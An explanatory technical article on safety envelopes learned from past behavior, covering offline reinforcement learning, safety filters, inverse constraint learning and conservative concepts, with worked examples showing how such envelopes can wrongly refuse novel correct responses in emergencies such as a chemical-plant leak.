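# Safety Envelopes Learned from Past Behavior and Novel Correct Responses

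## What a learned safety envelope is

A safety envelope is the set of actions an automated system may take or states it may enter. One component chooses the actions and a separate one enforces the envelope. In a self-driving car, for instance, the planner may try to move the car closer to the truck ahead, while the envelope sets the minimum distance it must keep. Engineers can derive such a limit from physics or write it as a rule. They can also infer it from records of what people or earlier controllers did, and the result is a learned safety envelope. Learned envelopes are most appealing where people have operated safely for years but nobody can write down what safe operation consists of.

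A safety envelope learned from past behavior may block the right response to an unusual emergency, because that response may be one no operator ever had reason to try. It can also allow a familiar action in a situation where that action now does harm. How likely either failure is depends on how engineers construct the envelope.

### States, actions and records

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from rewards. The *state* is the condition of a system and its surroundings at one moment. In a chemical plant, it would include the temperatures, pressures and any active alarms. An *action* is what the controller does next, such as half-closing a valve, and the *reward* is a number that rates the immediate result. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, often written π(a|s), the probability of taking action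 *a* in state *s*. A *trajectory* is a sequence of states, actions and rewards over time. The *value* of an action in a state, written Q(s,a), is the total reward the controller receives on average if it takes that action and then follows its policy.

Reinforcement learning usually proceeds by trial and error, which can be dangerous in a chemical plant. Offline reinforcement learning uses a fixed record instead. In the standard form that *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes, each entry in the record holds a state, the action taken, the reward and the next state. The *behavior policy* is the rule that produced the recorded actions. It may be unknown, and it may mix human demonstrations with random exploration by a robot, as *Wall Street Tree Search* (2022) points out. The *demonstrator* is the person or controller whose behavior was recorded. The record's *support* is the set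 of states and actions that occur in it, or that occur often enough to count. A situation is *out-of-distribution* if it is unlike the recorded ones by some stated measure.

The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a learner limited to a fixed record has no data on the consequences of actions that nobody took in a given state, and cannot get that data by trying them. More computation does not fill this gap. For example, a thousand entries in which an operator closed the valve do not, on their own, show what would have happened if the valve had stayed open.

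### Score, threshold and fallback

Any envelope that works at run time needs a score for each proposed action, a threshold the score must reach, and a fallback for when it does not. Control engineers use different names for these parts. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) reviews a large family of methods for overriding a robot's unsafe commands and finds that they all have a monitor that judges the proposed action, an intervention scheme that changes it, and a fallback policy that keeps the system safe. The monitor covers both the score and the threshold. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial, uses the same three-part definition.

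Ideally, a state's score is the closest the system would come to disaster if, from then on, the controller did nothing except stay as far from disaster as it could. The threshold is zero. This test is stricter than checking whether anything has gone wrong yet. In an example from Hsu and colleagues, a drone that has hit nothing is still unsafe if it is flying at an obstacle too fast to turn away. A filter with this score overrides only actions after which no controller could guarantee safety, so it would allow a correct action that no one had ever taken.

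The computation grows exponentially with the number of variables in the state, and Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at about six. Builders of real filters therefore settle for a smaller safe set. Some safe set is easy to find, since a robot that never moves will not bump into anything. Hsu and colleagues recall prototype self-driving cars that took the off-ramp because they could not ensure a safe merge onto a moderately busy highway. Excessive refusal is an old problem in safety engineering, and it arises even without learning from past behavior.

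Filters also differ in what they do when they reject an action. Some switch to the fallback. Others look for the permitted action closest to the proposed one, which gives smoother motion. In both cases, according to Wang and colleagues, the system stays safe if it starts in a state that the fallback can keep safe. This is because the filter approves an action only if the fallback would still work afterward, so a safe action is available at every step. The guarantee does not cover an emergency that begins outside those states because the usual fallback no longer works.

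### Where the limits come from

David Manheim's *Oversight of Unsafe Systems via Dynamic Safety Envelopes* (2018), a paper on how people could supervise machines that act too fast for them, sorts envelopes by where their limits come from. It begins with limits that engineers can prove safe because they know the system's dynamics, such as those in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules from the company Mobileye.

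The simplest of those rules concerns a car following another in the same lane. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, assume a bad case. The front car, at speed *w*, brakes as hard as *B*. The rear car, at speed *v*, goes on accelerating at up to α for a response time ρ, and only then brakes, at a rate of at least *b*. The smallest safe gap between them is

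d = vρ + ½αρ² + (v + αρ)² / (2b) − w² / (2B),

or zero if that comes out negative. The first three terms are the distance the rear car needs in order to stop, and the last is the distance the front car covers while stopping. Take two cars at 30 meters per second, a response time of half a second, α = 2, b = 5 and B = 8 meters per second squared (numbers chosen only for illustration). The safe gap is then about 55 meters.

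Here the score is the actual gap, the threshold is *d*, and the fallback, once the response time is over, is to brake at *b* or harder until the gap is safe again or the car stops. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car that responds this way never hits the one in front. Each dangerous stretch begins from a safe gap and ends, without a collision, in another safe gap or at a standstill. The proof fails if the front car brakes harder than *B*. Raising *B* would cover harder braking, but it also increases the required gap. At the extreme, every car ahead is treated as already stationary, the required gap grows from 55 meters to 111, and traffic no longer flows normally. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set such parameters.

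A maneuver passes the formula's test if it keeps the gap and fails if it does not, whether drivers perform it every day or have never performed it.

Manheim's second kind of limit is a fixed heuristic, and his example is the stock-market circuit breaker. Under the US rules in *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, the score is the day's fall in the S&P 500 index, and the thresholds are 7, 13 and 20 percent. At the first two thresholds, the fallback is a 15-minute halt in trading if the fall comes before 3:25 p.m. At the third, trading stops for the rest of the day. These thresholds aren't derived from a model of how markets work, so, as Manheim notes, they give much weaker assurance than a proof. A companion rule for single stocks comes a little closer to learning, because it bars trades outside a band centered on the stock's average price over the previous five minutes. Regulation still sets the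 width of the band.

Manheim placed his own proposal, the dynamic safety envelope, between proof and fixed heuristics. Automated tools would monitor current conditions and set limits, possibly with human oversight, and the system would act freely within them. He proposed this because machine-learning systems decide far faster than people can, so having a person check every decision loses much of the benefit of using such a system. He still wanted people involved because these systems fail when their context changes and opponents can craft inputs to mislead them. He therefore moved human oversight from individual decisions to the limits, which can change much more slowly, at the pace people take in a broad shift in circumstances.

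Manheim illustrated this with a program that bans propaganda accounts and learns from live data. An opponent could feed it messages designed to get innocent accounts banned. A separate detector would detect a change in the bots' behavior, and the program would then either stop and await review or leave the suspect data out of its training. A regulator or an industry body could hold the limits instead of the operator. Manheim called the idea a stopgap and knew of no such system in 2018.

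A limit that people revise over days will not change during a twenty-minute accident, so the old limit applies throughout, even though the situation is new. In the propaganda example, the signal for stopping is that something looks unusual, which is true of attacks but also of many harmless changes.

A learned envelope can fill this middle place by using the record of past behavior to supply what physics cannot. In *Safe AI*, Rueß and Burton (2022) describe an envelope as a deliberate underestimate of the states that are safe enough. They divide the world into the known safe, the known unsafe, the unknown safe and the unknown unsafe, and the envelope contains only the known safe. A correct response that nobody has tried would normally belong to the unknown safe. They aim to enlarge the known safe part, and consider learning from safe behavior promising where the limits are highly non-linear.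 But they concede that engineers still know very little about how to construct envelopes systematically.

### Records with and without failures

How a program learns a safety envelope depends on whether the record of past behavior contains failures. If someone has labeled the entries safe and unsafe, the program can look for what distinguishes them. Often, though, the record contains no failures. Robots usually run within a safe region, as *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* (2024) observes, so examples of violations are hard to collect. A program with only safe entries needs another source of information to distinguish safe from unsafe behavior.

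One source of contrast is the assumption that the demonstrator is efficient. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, infer that more efficient routes which a competent demonstrator passed up must have been unsafe. Two other methods use distance from the data, so "unsafe" comes to mean unlike the record. Robey, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, draw a small ball around every state an expert visited, wrap the whole region in a thin layer, and force the score to be negative throughout the layer, even if nothing bad ever happened there. The layer keeps the certified region inside the data, where their proof of safety holds. Castañeda, Nishimura and colleagues (2023), in *In-Distribution Barrier Functions*, first train a model to imitate the demonstrator and then draw random actions in recorded states.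 When the model gives an action a low enough probability, they compute the state it would lead to one step later and use that state as an example of "unsafe".

A system that relies on a score fitted to data has good reason to stay close to that data, because the score is unreliable far from it. Tabbara and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism*, accept this argument even though their data includes labeled failures. They train the filter to score familiar states above unfamiliar ones "even if both are safe". Yu, Farrell and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Control Barriers from Offline Data*, also use out-of-distribution analysis, but to extend labels from a few entries to the rest of their data. Labels therefore make it possible to distinguish dangerous states from unfamiliar ones, but a filter trained with them can still score safe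 states lower for being unfamiliar.

A detector trained without labels can perform poorly, as it did in one recent test on language models. In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) built a detector from the internal activations of six models, using only safe examples. It labels an example unsafe if it lies too far from the nearest cluster of safe ones. They then added two kinds of harmless text that were absent from its training. The chance that the detector ranked a random unsafe example above a random harmless one ranged from 0.265 to 0.750 across the models, and was below 0.5 for three of the six. The false-alarm rate on harmless text ranged from 12 to 92 percent. Calibrating the detector on 1 percent of the unsafe data and 1 percent of the unfamiliar harmless data cut that rate to at most 4.1 percent.

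That is a large improvement from a small number of labels. But it requires someone to have already seen the new kind of harmless input and labeled some examples, which is impossible in a first-of-its-kind emergency. Chen and colleagues point out that detectors trained on labeled danger also make mistakes on unfamiliar harmless inputs, and that they depend on future dangers resembling past ones.

### A plant with a thousand alarms

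A record can be misleading. For example, an imaginary plant has a log of 1,000 instances of an alarm, each with the operators' response and an outcome scored from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). Then a new kind of leak sets off the same alarm.

| Response | Times in the log | Average outcome in the log | True value in the new leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throttle the flow | 979 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Hold the flow | 20 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
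| Flood the system | 1 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

The behavior policy, estimated from the log, throttles with probability 0.979, holds with probability 0.02 and floods with probability 0.001. Flooding is now the right response. An envelope that blocks flooding and throttles instead makes a *false rejection*, which means it rejects an action that would have been safe and at least as good as its replacement. The controller gets no warning that this case is different, because the alarm is the same as always.

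Two separate errors keep the log from giving the right answer. The 0.6 for flooding rests on a single trial, which could have been lucky or unlucky. Throttling is overrated by 0.7 because its 979 trials come from other situations. With that many trials, the standard error of the average is at most 0.016, so the figure is reliable for the old leaks.

Fixing one error does not fix the other. If the operators had flooded the system a thousand times during old leaks, with the same average of 0.6, flooding would be well tested, but throttling would still look better. If instead someone had discovered in time what throttling and holding are worth in the new leak, flooding would look best even with only one trial, but an envelope that bars rare actions would still block it.

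## What counts as a novel correct response, and when refusing one matters

In the plant example, operators had flooded the system only once, during an earlier leak, and nobody had encountered the new leak before. Whether flooding counts as unprecedented depends on whether the situation, the action, the pairing of the two, or the order of the steps has to be new.

A situation is new when its state lies outside the support of the record, but that alone does not determine the right response. A driver who meets snow for the first time should still brake for a pedestrian, only earlier. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, study monitors that reject a neural network's unreliable outputs, and they find a similar difference among images. If someone shows a frog to a program that can only answer "cat" or "dog", both answers are wrong, so rejecting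 its answer loses nothing. The program can still answer correctly when shown a dog in bad light, but a monitor that rejects odd-looking pictures may throw that answer away.

An action is literally new if it appears nowhere in the record, even if it differs only slightly from recorded ones. If operators have set a valve to 80 percent and to 85 percent, then 83 percent is new, but no engineer would want an envelope to refuse it for that reason. To be workable, a definition needs someone to choose a distance below which two actions count as the same.

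A familiar action can be new to a situation. Drivers reverse in parking lots every day, but hardly any have reversed along a highway, though that would be right if the bridge ahead had just collapsed and the road behind were empty. An envelope that scores actions alone would allow reversing on the highway, while one that scores actions given the state, as π(a|s) does, would assign it a probability near zero. Flooding the plant during the new leak is another example.

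A sequence can also be new even though every step is routine. Suppose operators often open a drain while the feed valve is shut, and the feed valve while the drain is shut. Then a fault requires them to flush the line with both open. If the state includes the valve positions, the second step creates a combination absent from past behavior, and the envelope may refuse it, leaving the flush half done. If the state omits them, both steps look ordinary and the envelope allows the sequence, but it would also allow a harmful sequence of ordinary-looking steps.

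### One action under several descriptions

Courts that follow precedent have to decide what counts as the same case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* gives the example of a manufacturer held liable when a person fell ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle with a decomposing snail in it. The ginger beer can be described as a beverage, a consumable, an article for human use or a thing that can injure people if made carelessly. A badly made ladder fits only the last two descriptions, so whether the ruling covers it depends on which description is used. Lawyers usually decide how general the description should be by reading the court's reasons. A log of valve settings contains no reasons, so whoever chooses its categories decides which cases count as the same.

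In the plant's log, flooding is one entry in 1,000. If the log had only two categories, "change the flow" and "hold the flow", flooding would fall in a category with 980 entries, and an envelope that bars actions making up less than 1 percent of entries would allow it. If the log also separated entries by exact flow rate, hour and operator, nearly every entry would be unique, and the same envelope would refuse almost everything, including throttling.

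Continuous measurements have this problem too. Suppose operators have set the diameter *d* of a round opening, measured as a fraction of its maximum, equally often across the range from 0 to 1. If the log records diameters, the density (the probability per unit of the logged quantity) is 1 at every setting. If it records the same settings as areas, *a* = *d*², the density is 1/(2*d*), which is 5 at a diameter of 0.1 and about 0.56 at 0.9. An envelope that refuses settings with a density below 0.6 therefore accepts every setting if the log records diameters, but refuses every diameter above 0.83 if it records areas.

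*Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) proves a general version. For any density that is positive everywhere, and any scores that vary continuously across points and stay above some positive number, a reversible change of description can make the density at each point equal its score. In two or more dimensions, a reversible change can also swap the densities of an ordinary point and an outlier while leaving the distribution unchanged. Both proofs assume a perfect model of the data, so more data does not help.

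Le Lan and Dinh see more promise in dividing the data's density by a second density that represents anomalies. Redescribing the data multiplies both densities by the same factor, so their ratio does not change. But this method requires guessing how anomalies are distributed. For a safety envelope, that means having some idea of what dangerous actions look like, which a record without failures does not provide.

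The underlying difficulty is that the probability of an event can change with how one classifies it, which philosophers call the reference class problem. Some regard it as a defect of the view that probabilities are frequencies, but the philosopher Alan Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that the rival views have their own versions. According to *Resolving the reference class problem at scale*, statistical tools can keep the problem small in predictions for many individuals at once but cannot solve it for one individual. An emergency unlike any other is closer to the case of one individual.

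This doesn't make all descriptions equally good. Pressure and flow rate are relevant to whether a plant will explode, while the operator's name is mostly irrelevant. But engineers know this from understanding the plant, and they have to use that knowledge to interpret the log.

### Right beforehand and right in hindsight

"Correct" also needs a definition. *Ifs and Oughts* (2010), a philosophy paper, opens with ten miners who are all in the same shaft, either A or B, as flood water approaches. The rescuers don't know which shaft the miners are in and have only enough sandbags to block one. Blocking the miners' shaft saves all ten, blocking the other drowns all ten, and blocking neither drowns one. The paper treats it as obvious that the rescuers should block neither. If the miners are equally likely to be in either shaft, blocking one saves five on average, while blocking neither saves nine.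 Yet the rescuers know in advance that blocking neither won't have the best outcome, because blocking the miners' shaft would save all ten.

People find it hard to keep the two standards apart. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) had subjects judge decisions whose outcomes they already knew. One of the experiments had only 20 participants, and Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated it with 692 in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*. Participants read about a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 percent of patients die from it. Each participant read that the operation had either succeeded or failed, then rated the decision to go ahead. Ratings were 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations higher after a success. Even among participants who said the outcome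 should not count, the difference was 0.64 standard deviations.

If people label the actions in a log as safe or unsafe by their outcomes, the envelope will include reckless actions that happened to work and exclude sound ones that ended badly.

In the plant, the answer depends on what anyone could have known. If the alarm is the only evidence, throttling is the right choice beforehand, since its average in the log is 0.8 against 0.6 for flooding. Refusing to flood is then bad luck that a better envelope could not have avoided. If a technician has seen the leak and understood it, flooding is the right choice beforehand, and an envelope that still refuses it is badly designed. Both refusals are false rejections, because the term concerns how good the action really was in that situation.

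### Familiar mistakes and unfamiliar successes

New actions that are wrongly rejected belong to what Rueß and Burton call the unknown safe. An envelope that rejects everything unknown also rejects the unknown unsafe, which is the reason for having it. It can't distinguish the two, so rejecting an untried action may prevent harm or block a safe action.

Throttling during the new leak is a different mistake, because the envelope lists it as known safe when it belongs to the unknown unsafe. Rueß and Burton want engineers to keep adapting envelopes as conditions and hazards change, because an action can stop being safe without anyone noticing.

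Guérin and colleagues tested image classifiers with a simulated perfect novelty detector, which rejected every image from outside the familiar data and accepted every image from inside it. Across 27 test sets and two network designs, they measured how many of the classifiers' mistakes it caught and how many correct answers it rejected. When the outside images showed kinds of objects the network had never learned, the detector still missed more than 7 percent of the mistakes in the median case, because the network also gets familiar images wrong. It did worse when the outside images were altered versions of familiar ones, and it also rejected many correct answers. In one illustration, brightening the images lowered a network's accuracy from 94 to 80 percent. A detector that rejected all the brightened images would discard about four correct answers for every wrong one.

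The data that defines "normal" for a monitor can contain mistakes too. One network misclassified 127 of the 50,000 images it had trained on. Guérin and colleagues removed such images from the data used to define "normal" for one simple monitor. On average, the monitor then caught 77 percent of mistakes, up from 75, and the share of its rejections that were justified stayed at 68 percent. The gain was small, but the same cleaning makes sense for a log of human actions, which will include some wrong actions that did no visible harm.

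They conclude that developers should grade monitors by the mistakes they catch rather than by how well they detect novelty. That is easy with labeled images, but for an action nobody has taken, someone has to find out by other means whether it would have worked.

### Two false-rejection rates

Take all the proposed actions that would be safe and at least as good as the fallback. The overall false-rejection rate is the share of them that the envelope refuses. The false-rejection rate for new actions is the same share among those that are also unprecedented. If *u* is the fraction that are unprecedented, then

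overall rate = (1 − *u*) × rate for familiar actions + *u* × rate for new actions.

When *u* is small, the last term is close to zero. Suppose a planner proposes 10,000 such actions in a year of normal operation, 20 of them unprecedented, and the envelope refuses 50 of the familiar ones and all 20 of the new ones. Its refusal rate is 100 percent for new actions but only 0.7 percent overall. Had it allowed all 20, the overall rate would have been 0.5 percent. An engineer watching only the overall rate could hardly distinguish an envelope that refuses every good new action from one that refuses none.

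In an emergency, the share of good responses that are unprecedented, *u*, can rise sharply. If it reaches half, the same envelope refuses just over 50 percent of all good responses, with no change to its settings.

Testing an envelope on held-back log entries doesn't show how often it wrongly refuses new actions, because operators have already taken every action in the log. To estimate that rate, engineers need a fair number of untried actions that they know to be good, perhaps from physics or simulation. If an envelope refuses none of 20 such actions, its true rate of wrong refusals could still be as high as about 14 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

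### When to allow an untried action

How much a refusal costs depends on what happens instead. Let *p* be the probability that the proposed action turns out well, *G* the value if it does, *B* the value if it does not, and *F* the value of the fallback. Allowing the action is better on average when

*pG* + (1 − *p*)*B* > *F*, which means *p* > (*F* − *B*) / (*G* − *B*).

If a good outcome is worth 1 and a bad one 0, the rule reduces to *p* > *F*. In ordinary operation, the fallback might be worth 0.95 if, for example, stopping the machine loses an hour of production, so the action must be more than 95 percent likely to succeed. If the fallback is worth only 0.1, the threshold drops to 10 percent. In the miners case, the fallback is to block neither shaft, which saves nine of ten, so the rescuers should block a shaft only if they are more than 90 percent sure that the miners are in it.

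Now suppose engineers set the threshold at 0.95 in ordinary operation and leave it there. On average, refusing an action with a 60 percent chance of success gains 0.35 in ordinary operation but loses 0.5 once the fallback's value has dropped to 0.1. The threshold is therefore too strict when the fallback has become bad, even if the envelope estimates *p* perfectly.

How far the threshold should fall depends on the worst case. If the untried action could release gas over a town, a bad outcome might be worth −10 on the same scale. The required probability is then 99.5 percent with the good fallback and still 92 percent with the bad fallback. A bad fallback justifies much more risk only if the new action can't do much worse than the fallback will.

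To apply the rule, the controller also needs an estimate of the fallback's current value, and the plant's log gives a figure that is much too high for throttling. The controller could improve on that figure without being certain that the value had fallen. If it assigned a 50 percent probability to a drop from 0.95 to 0.1, the fallback's expected value would be 0.525, and the rule would allow an action with a 60 percent chance of success.

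The other input, *p*, is harder to get from a learned envelope. If the envelope's score measures only familiarity, lowering the threshold allows dangerous actions along with good ones.

### Deliberately narrow categories

False rejections are easiest to justify when a powerful system is searching for ways to satisfy an imperfect goal. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes "conservative concepts" for such cases. Suppose engineers show a system 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects, then ask for a screwdriver. The simplest category that fits the examples may also include extremely tiny screwdrivers, and the system may make those because they are cheap to produce. The narrowest category contains only the 10,000 example screwdrivers, and since the system can't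 copy any of them exactly, it makes nothing. A conservative concept would be broader than the narrowest category but narrower than the simplest one.

Their reason comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. If a system optimizes over many variables and its objective includes only some of them, it will often push the others to extremes, including ones people care about. The system's search therefore favors untried actions that exploit gaps in the objective, so *p* is lower for the untried actions it proposes than for one picked at random.

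Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrates the idea in Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary*. Someone has a category of numbers in mind and says that it includes 3, 5, 13 and 19, but not 4, 14 and 28. "All odd numbers" fits these examples, as do the more conservative "odd numbers between 3 and 19" and "primes between 3 and 19". The number 23 would be correct if the person meant all odd numbers or all primes, but both of the narrower categories exclude it. Excluding it would be right if the person meant only numbers below 20, which the examples don't rule out.

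In a second example, a system has seen five burritos and five other things, and has to make a burrito that is safe to eat. Its designers could add poisoned burritos as counterexamples, but they would have to think of botulinum toxin, ricin, radioactive iodine and every other poison. A narrow category might exclude all of these, because none of the five good burritos contained any. In the discussion below the page, a reader asks whether ordinary methods that penalize false positives heavily would do the same. The reply is that the examples may be ambiguous in ways the designers don't know about. If the examples include no poisoned burritos, even a huge penalty for accepting one has no effect.

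All the terms of the allow-or-refuse rule favor refusal here. Going without a burrito does little harm, eating a poisoned one is a disaster, and the search makes strange candidates more likely than usual to be bad. In an emergency, the harm from going without is the first of these to change.

Both texts allow for asking a person. Yudkowsky suggests that the system could flag an unusual step and have the user check it, which works if there is time. Taylor and colleagues suggest limiting the concept to unambiguously positive cases. They describe a method called KWIK ("knows what it knows") that could help find these cases. The learner keeps every hypothesis that still fits and answers only when they all agree. If the hypotheses were "odd" and "prime", it would accept 23, which is both, and ask about 9, which is odd but not prime. It could therefore allow a new case without having seen one like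 it. But efficient versions exist only for simple sets of hypotheses, and the guarantees require the right hypothesis to be in the set. Taylor and colleagues also doubt whether "conservative concepts" form a natural category.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2016) objected that the burrito example blurs two problems. In the first, designers might hope that the system extends "burrito" to new cases as they intend, which he felt hopeless about. In the second, they might define a burrito as whatever some checking process would approve, given enough time. A learner that could recognize definite burritos would then do well by making only those, without special work on conservatism. This second option depends on a check that someone can run, and a fast-moving emergency may not leave time for one.

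Yudkowsky himself worries that if safety rests on the narrow category, a strong enough search may find something dangerous inside it. He also hopes that a conservative system would keep to approved kinds of options even after many new ones became available. That helps when the new options are the dangerous ones. With the plant's new leak, the danger comes from throttling, which is the old option, and a system that kept to approved options would go on doing it.

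Stuart Armstrong works on the opposite response, which he calls concept extrapolation. In a 2022 podcast interview, AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he starts from cases where the features underlying a goal break down, as the ether did in physics. The task is then to extend the goal to the new conditions. For the plant, that would mean working out what throttling was meant to achieve and looking for another action that achieves it.

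## Reading prohibitions from what experts did not do

A record with no failures can still reveal dangers, because it shows what the experts passed up. Suppose the operator of a delivery robot always drives it around a courtyard, although cutting across would save a minute. If the operator was trying to save time, something must have made the courtyard off limits. Inverse constraint learning automates this reasoning. Given demonstrations and a known reward function, it searches for behavior that would have received a higher reward than the expert's, and infers that this behavior was forbidden.

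*A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the procedure on a grid where the goal is to reach a target square by the shortest path. With no constraints, the program's best path is a straight line. The expert went another way, so the program marks as forbidden a stretch of the line that the expert never visited, then looks for the best path that avoids it. It repeats this with each new path until its best path matches the expert's.

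### From a likelihood to a ban on everything else

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave this reasoning a probability model. They assume that experts usually choose high-reward trajectories but sometimes settle for worse ones. A trajectory ξ with total reward R(ξ) then has probability

P(ξ) = exp(R(ξ)) / Z,

where Z is the sum of exp(R) over all permitted trajectories. Forbidding a trajectory removes its term from Z, which makes every remaining trajectory more likely. The constraints that fit best are therefore those that remove the most probability without removing anything the expert did.

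Suppose the robot has three routes: across the courtyard (reward 10), around it (9) and through the basement (2). With nothing forbidden, the model gives them probabilities of 73 percent, 27 percent and 0.02 percent. The probability that ten demonstrations all go around is about two in a million. Forbidding the courtyard raises that probability to 99.1 percent, and forbidding the basement as well raises it to 100 percent.

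That last step is a mistake because hardly anyone would have used the basement anyway, so its absence from the record is almost no evidence of danger. Forbidding it still improves the fit a little, however. Scobee and Sastry point out that if a program may forbid any combination of states and actions, it always gets the best fit by forbidding everything the expert did not do. They avoid this by adding one constraint at a time and stopping when the next would improve the fit by less than a set threshold. With a sensible threshold, the program would forbid the courtyard but not the basement.

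They tested this on a 9-by-9 grid with 100 simulated demonstrations. The program found most of the true constraints but missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because hardly any agent would have moved that way even without the ban. Lower thresholds and fewer demonstrations both produced more false constraints. In a second test, 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on the floor. The program located the obstacle but also marked three empty squares as forbidden.

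Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, recast the search as a game between two programs. The policy player looks for the behavior that earns the most reward while breaking the current constraint no more than the expert does. The constraint player then picks the constraint that most clearly separates the policy player's behavior from the expert's. If J(π, c) is the total cost that policy π runs up on average under constraint *c*, and π_E is the expert's policy, the constraint player maximizes

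J(π, c) − J(π_E, c).

The two players take turns, and the constraint player takes all the earlier rounds into account. Kim and colleagues prove that, after enough rounds, the best policy under at least one of the constraints earns no less than the expert and breaks the true constraint hardly more than the expert does. The proof assumes that the constraint player can choose the true constraint.

This guarantee covers only the expert's own task, and the learned constraint can still be far too broad. Programmers commonly add some randomness to the policy during training, so that it has at least a small probability of visiting every reachable state. The constraint player gains by penalizing any state that the policy player visits and the expert does not, and it loses nothing because the penalty never applies to the expert. If it can choose any function of the state, its best move is to penalize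 all such states. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the usual result is "overly conservative constraints that forbid all behavior that the expert did not take". This does no harm on the original task, where the expert's approach remains allowed, but it may rule out every good solution to a new task.

### What demonstrations can identify

Chou and colleagues asked which states a program can prove unsafe from demonstrations. If the expert passed up a path that better met its objective, at least one state on that path must be unsafe, but the path may contain dozens of states and nothing shows which one it is. A program can prove a particular state unsafe only if it knows that all the others on the path are safe, so the path must enter the unsafe region once and leave at the next step. Chou and colleagues prove that if a system moves at most a distance Δx per time step, the only states a program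 can prove unsafe lie within Δx of the region's edge. If the system moves continuously, a program can prove only states on the edge itself unsafe.

A 5-by-5 grid with a U-shaped unsafe region illustrates the limits. Each of the 25 cells could be safe or unsafe, which makes about 34 million possible maps. Four demonstrations reduce these to 256 if the program uses only the fact that the visited cells are safe. If it also infers that every shorter path must contain an unsafe cell, only 3 maps remain. No further demonstration can distinguish these three, because no task has a shorter path that crosses just one of the two cells still in doubt.

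An engineer then has to decide what to do about the doubtful cells. An envelope that refuses only the cells marked unsafe on all three maps never refuses a safe cell, provided the expert took the shortest safe paths, but it may let the system enter unsafe ones. An envelope that refuses every cell marked unsafe on at least one map is more cautious, but it may refuse safe cells.

Real demonstrators are not perfectly efficient, so in a simulator test with human drivers, Chou and colleagues treated an alternative route as certainly unsafe only if it scored below 90 percent of the driver's own route on the quantity drivers were assumed to minimize. Between 90 and 100 percent, the assumed probability that the route was unsafe fell steadily from 1 to 0. The program's map of the unsafe region had a larger error than in any of their other experiments, which they expected because some of the assumed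 labels were wrong.

### Four premises and a new leak

"The expert never did this" implies "this is forbidden" only with the help of four premises:

- The expert knew of the action.
- The expert could have taken it.
- The expert would have gained by taking it.
- The expert faced the same situation as the one at hand.

If all the assumptions behind inferring a prohibition from what experts did not do hold, a competent expert must have had some reason to avoid the action, and that reason still applies. In a new emergency, some of those assumptions usually fail.

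Take the plant with the new leak, and suppose the log lacked its single entry for flooding. (With that entry, Scobee and Sastry's method could not forbid flooding at all, because it never forbids anything a demonstrator did. By the same rule, it could not forbid throttling either, which is now the dangerous response.)

The operators presumably knew about flooding, and they could have flooded the system, so the premises about knowledge and ability both hold here. The knowledge premise would fail for an improvised response that had not occurred to anyone, such as using a fire hose to cool a tank. The ability premise would fail for a bypass pipe that engineers installed last month, because no earlier operator could have opened it.

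The premise about gain does not hold. If flooding was worth 0.6 in the old leaks and throttling 0.8, the operators had good reason to throttle even if nobody had forbidden flooding. Many emergency responses, such as ditching an airplane or flooding a plant, sacrifice so much that they become right only once the ordinary responses have stopped working. We would therefore expect them to be absent from the record of ordinary operation whether or not they are dangerous.

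A program that knows the reward can allow for this. Scobee and Sastry's method, with its threshold, could leave flooding permitted for the same reason that it leaves the basement permitted. But it would also permit an action that is both unattractive and deadly, just as it failed to learn the ban on the diagonal move. In ordinary operation, neither omission matters, because the system has no reason to try either action. In an emergency, both actions may become attractive, and the learned constraint does not distinguish between them.

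Inferring a prohibition also requires knowing what the expert counted as a gain. An operator may avoid an action that is better on average because it occasionally goes badly wrong. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021) addresses part of this problem by extending the method to systems with random outcomes and estimating the expert's tolerance for risk along with the constraints.

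In a new emergency, the premise that the situation is the same is false by definition, and a program cannot check it against the record. The form of the learned limit then matters a great deal, as an example from Liu and colleagues shows. The shortest path to a goal earns a reward of 10 but passes through a certain state, while a longer path avoids that state and earns 9. The expert always takes the longer path. A program could explain this with a ban on the state or with a penalty slightly larger than 1 for entering it, and both lead to the same behavior in the original setting.

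Suppose the program learns a penalty of 2, and then the longer path deteriorates until it earns only 7. Under the penalty, the shorter path is now better, at 8 to 7. Under the ban, the system keeps to the longer path, even if that path leads to disaster. But the penalty of 2 is a guess, because the demonstrations show only that the expert valued avoiding the state at 1 or more, which could be true of a muddy patch or a minefield. A learned ban is too strict if the state is only muddy, and a learned penalty may be too small to keep the system out of a minefield.

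### More tasks and narrower families

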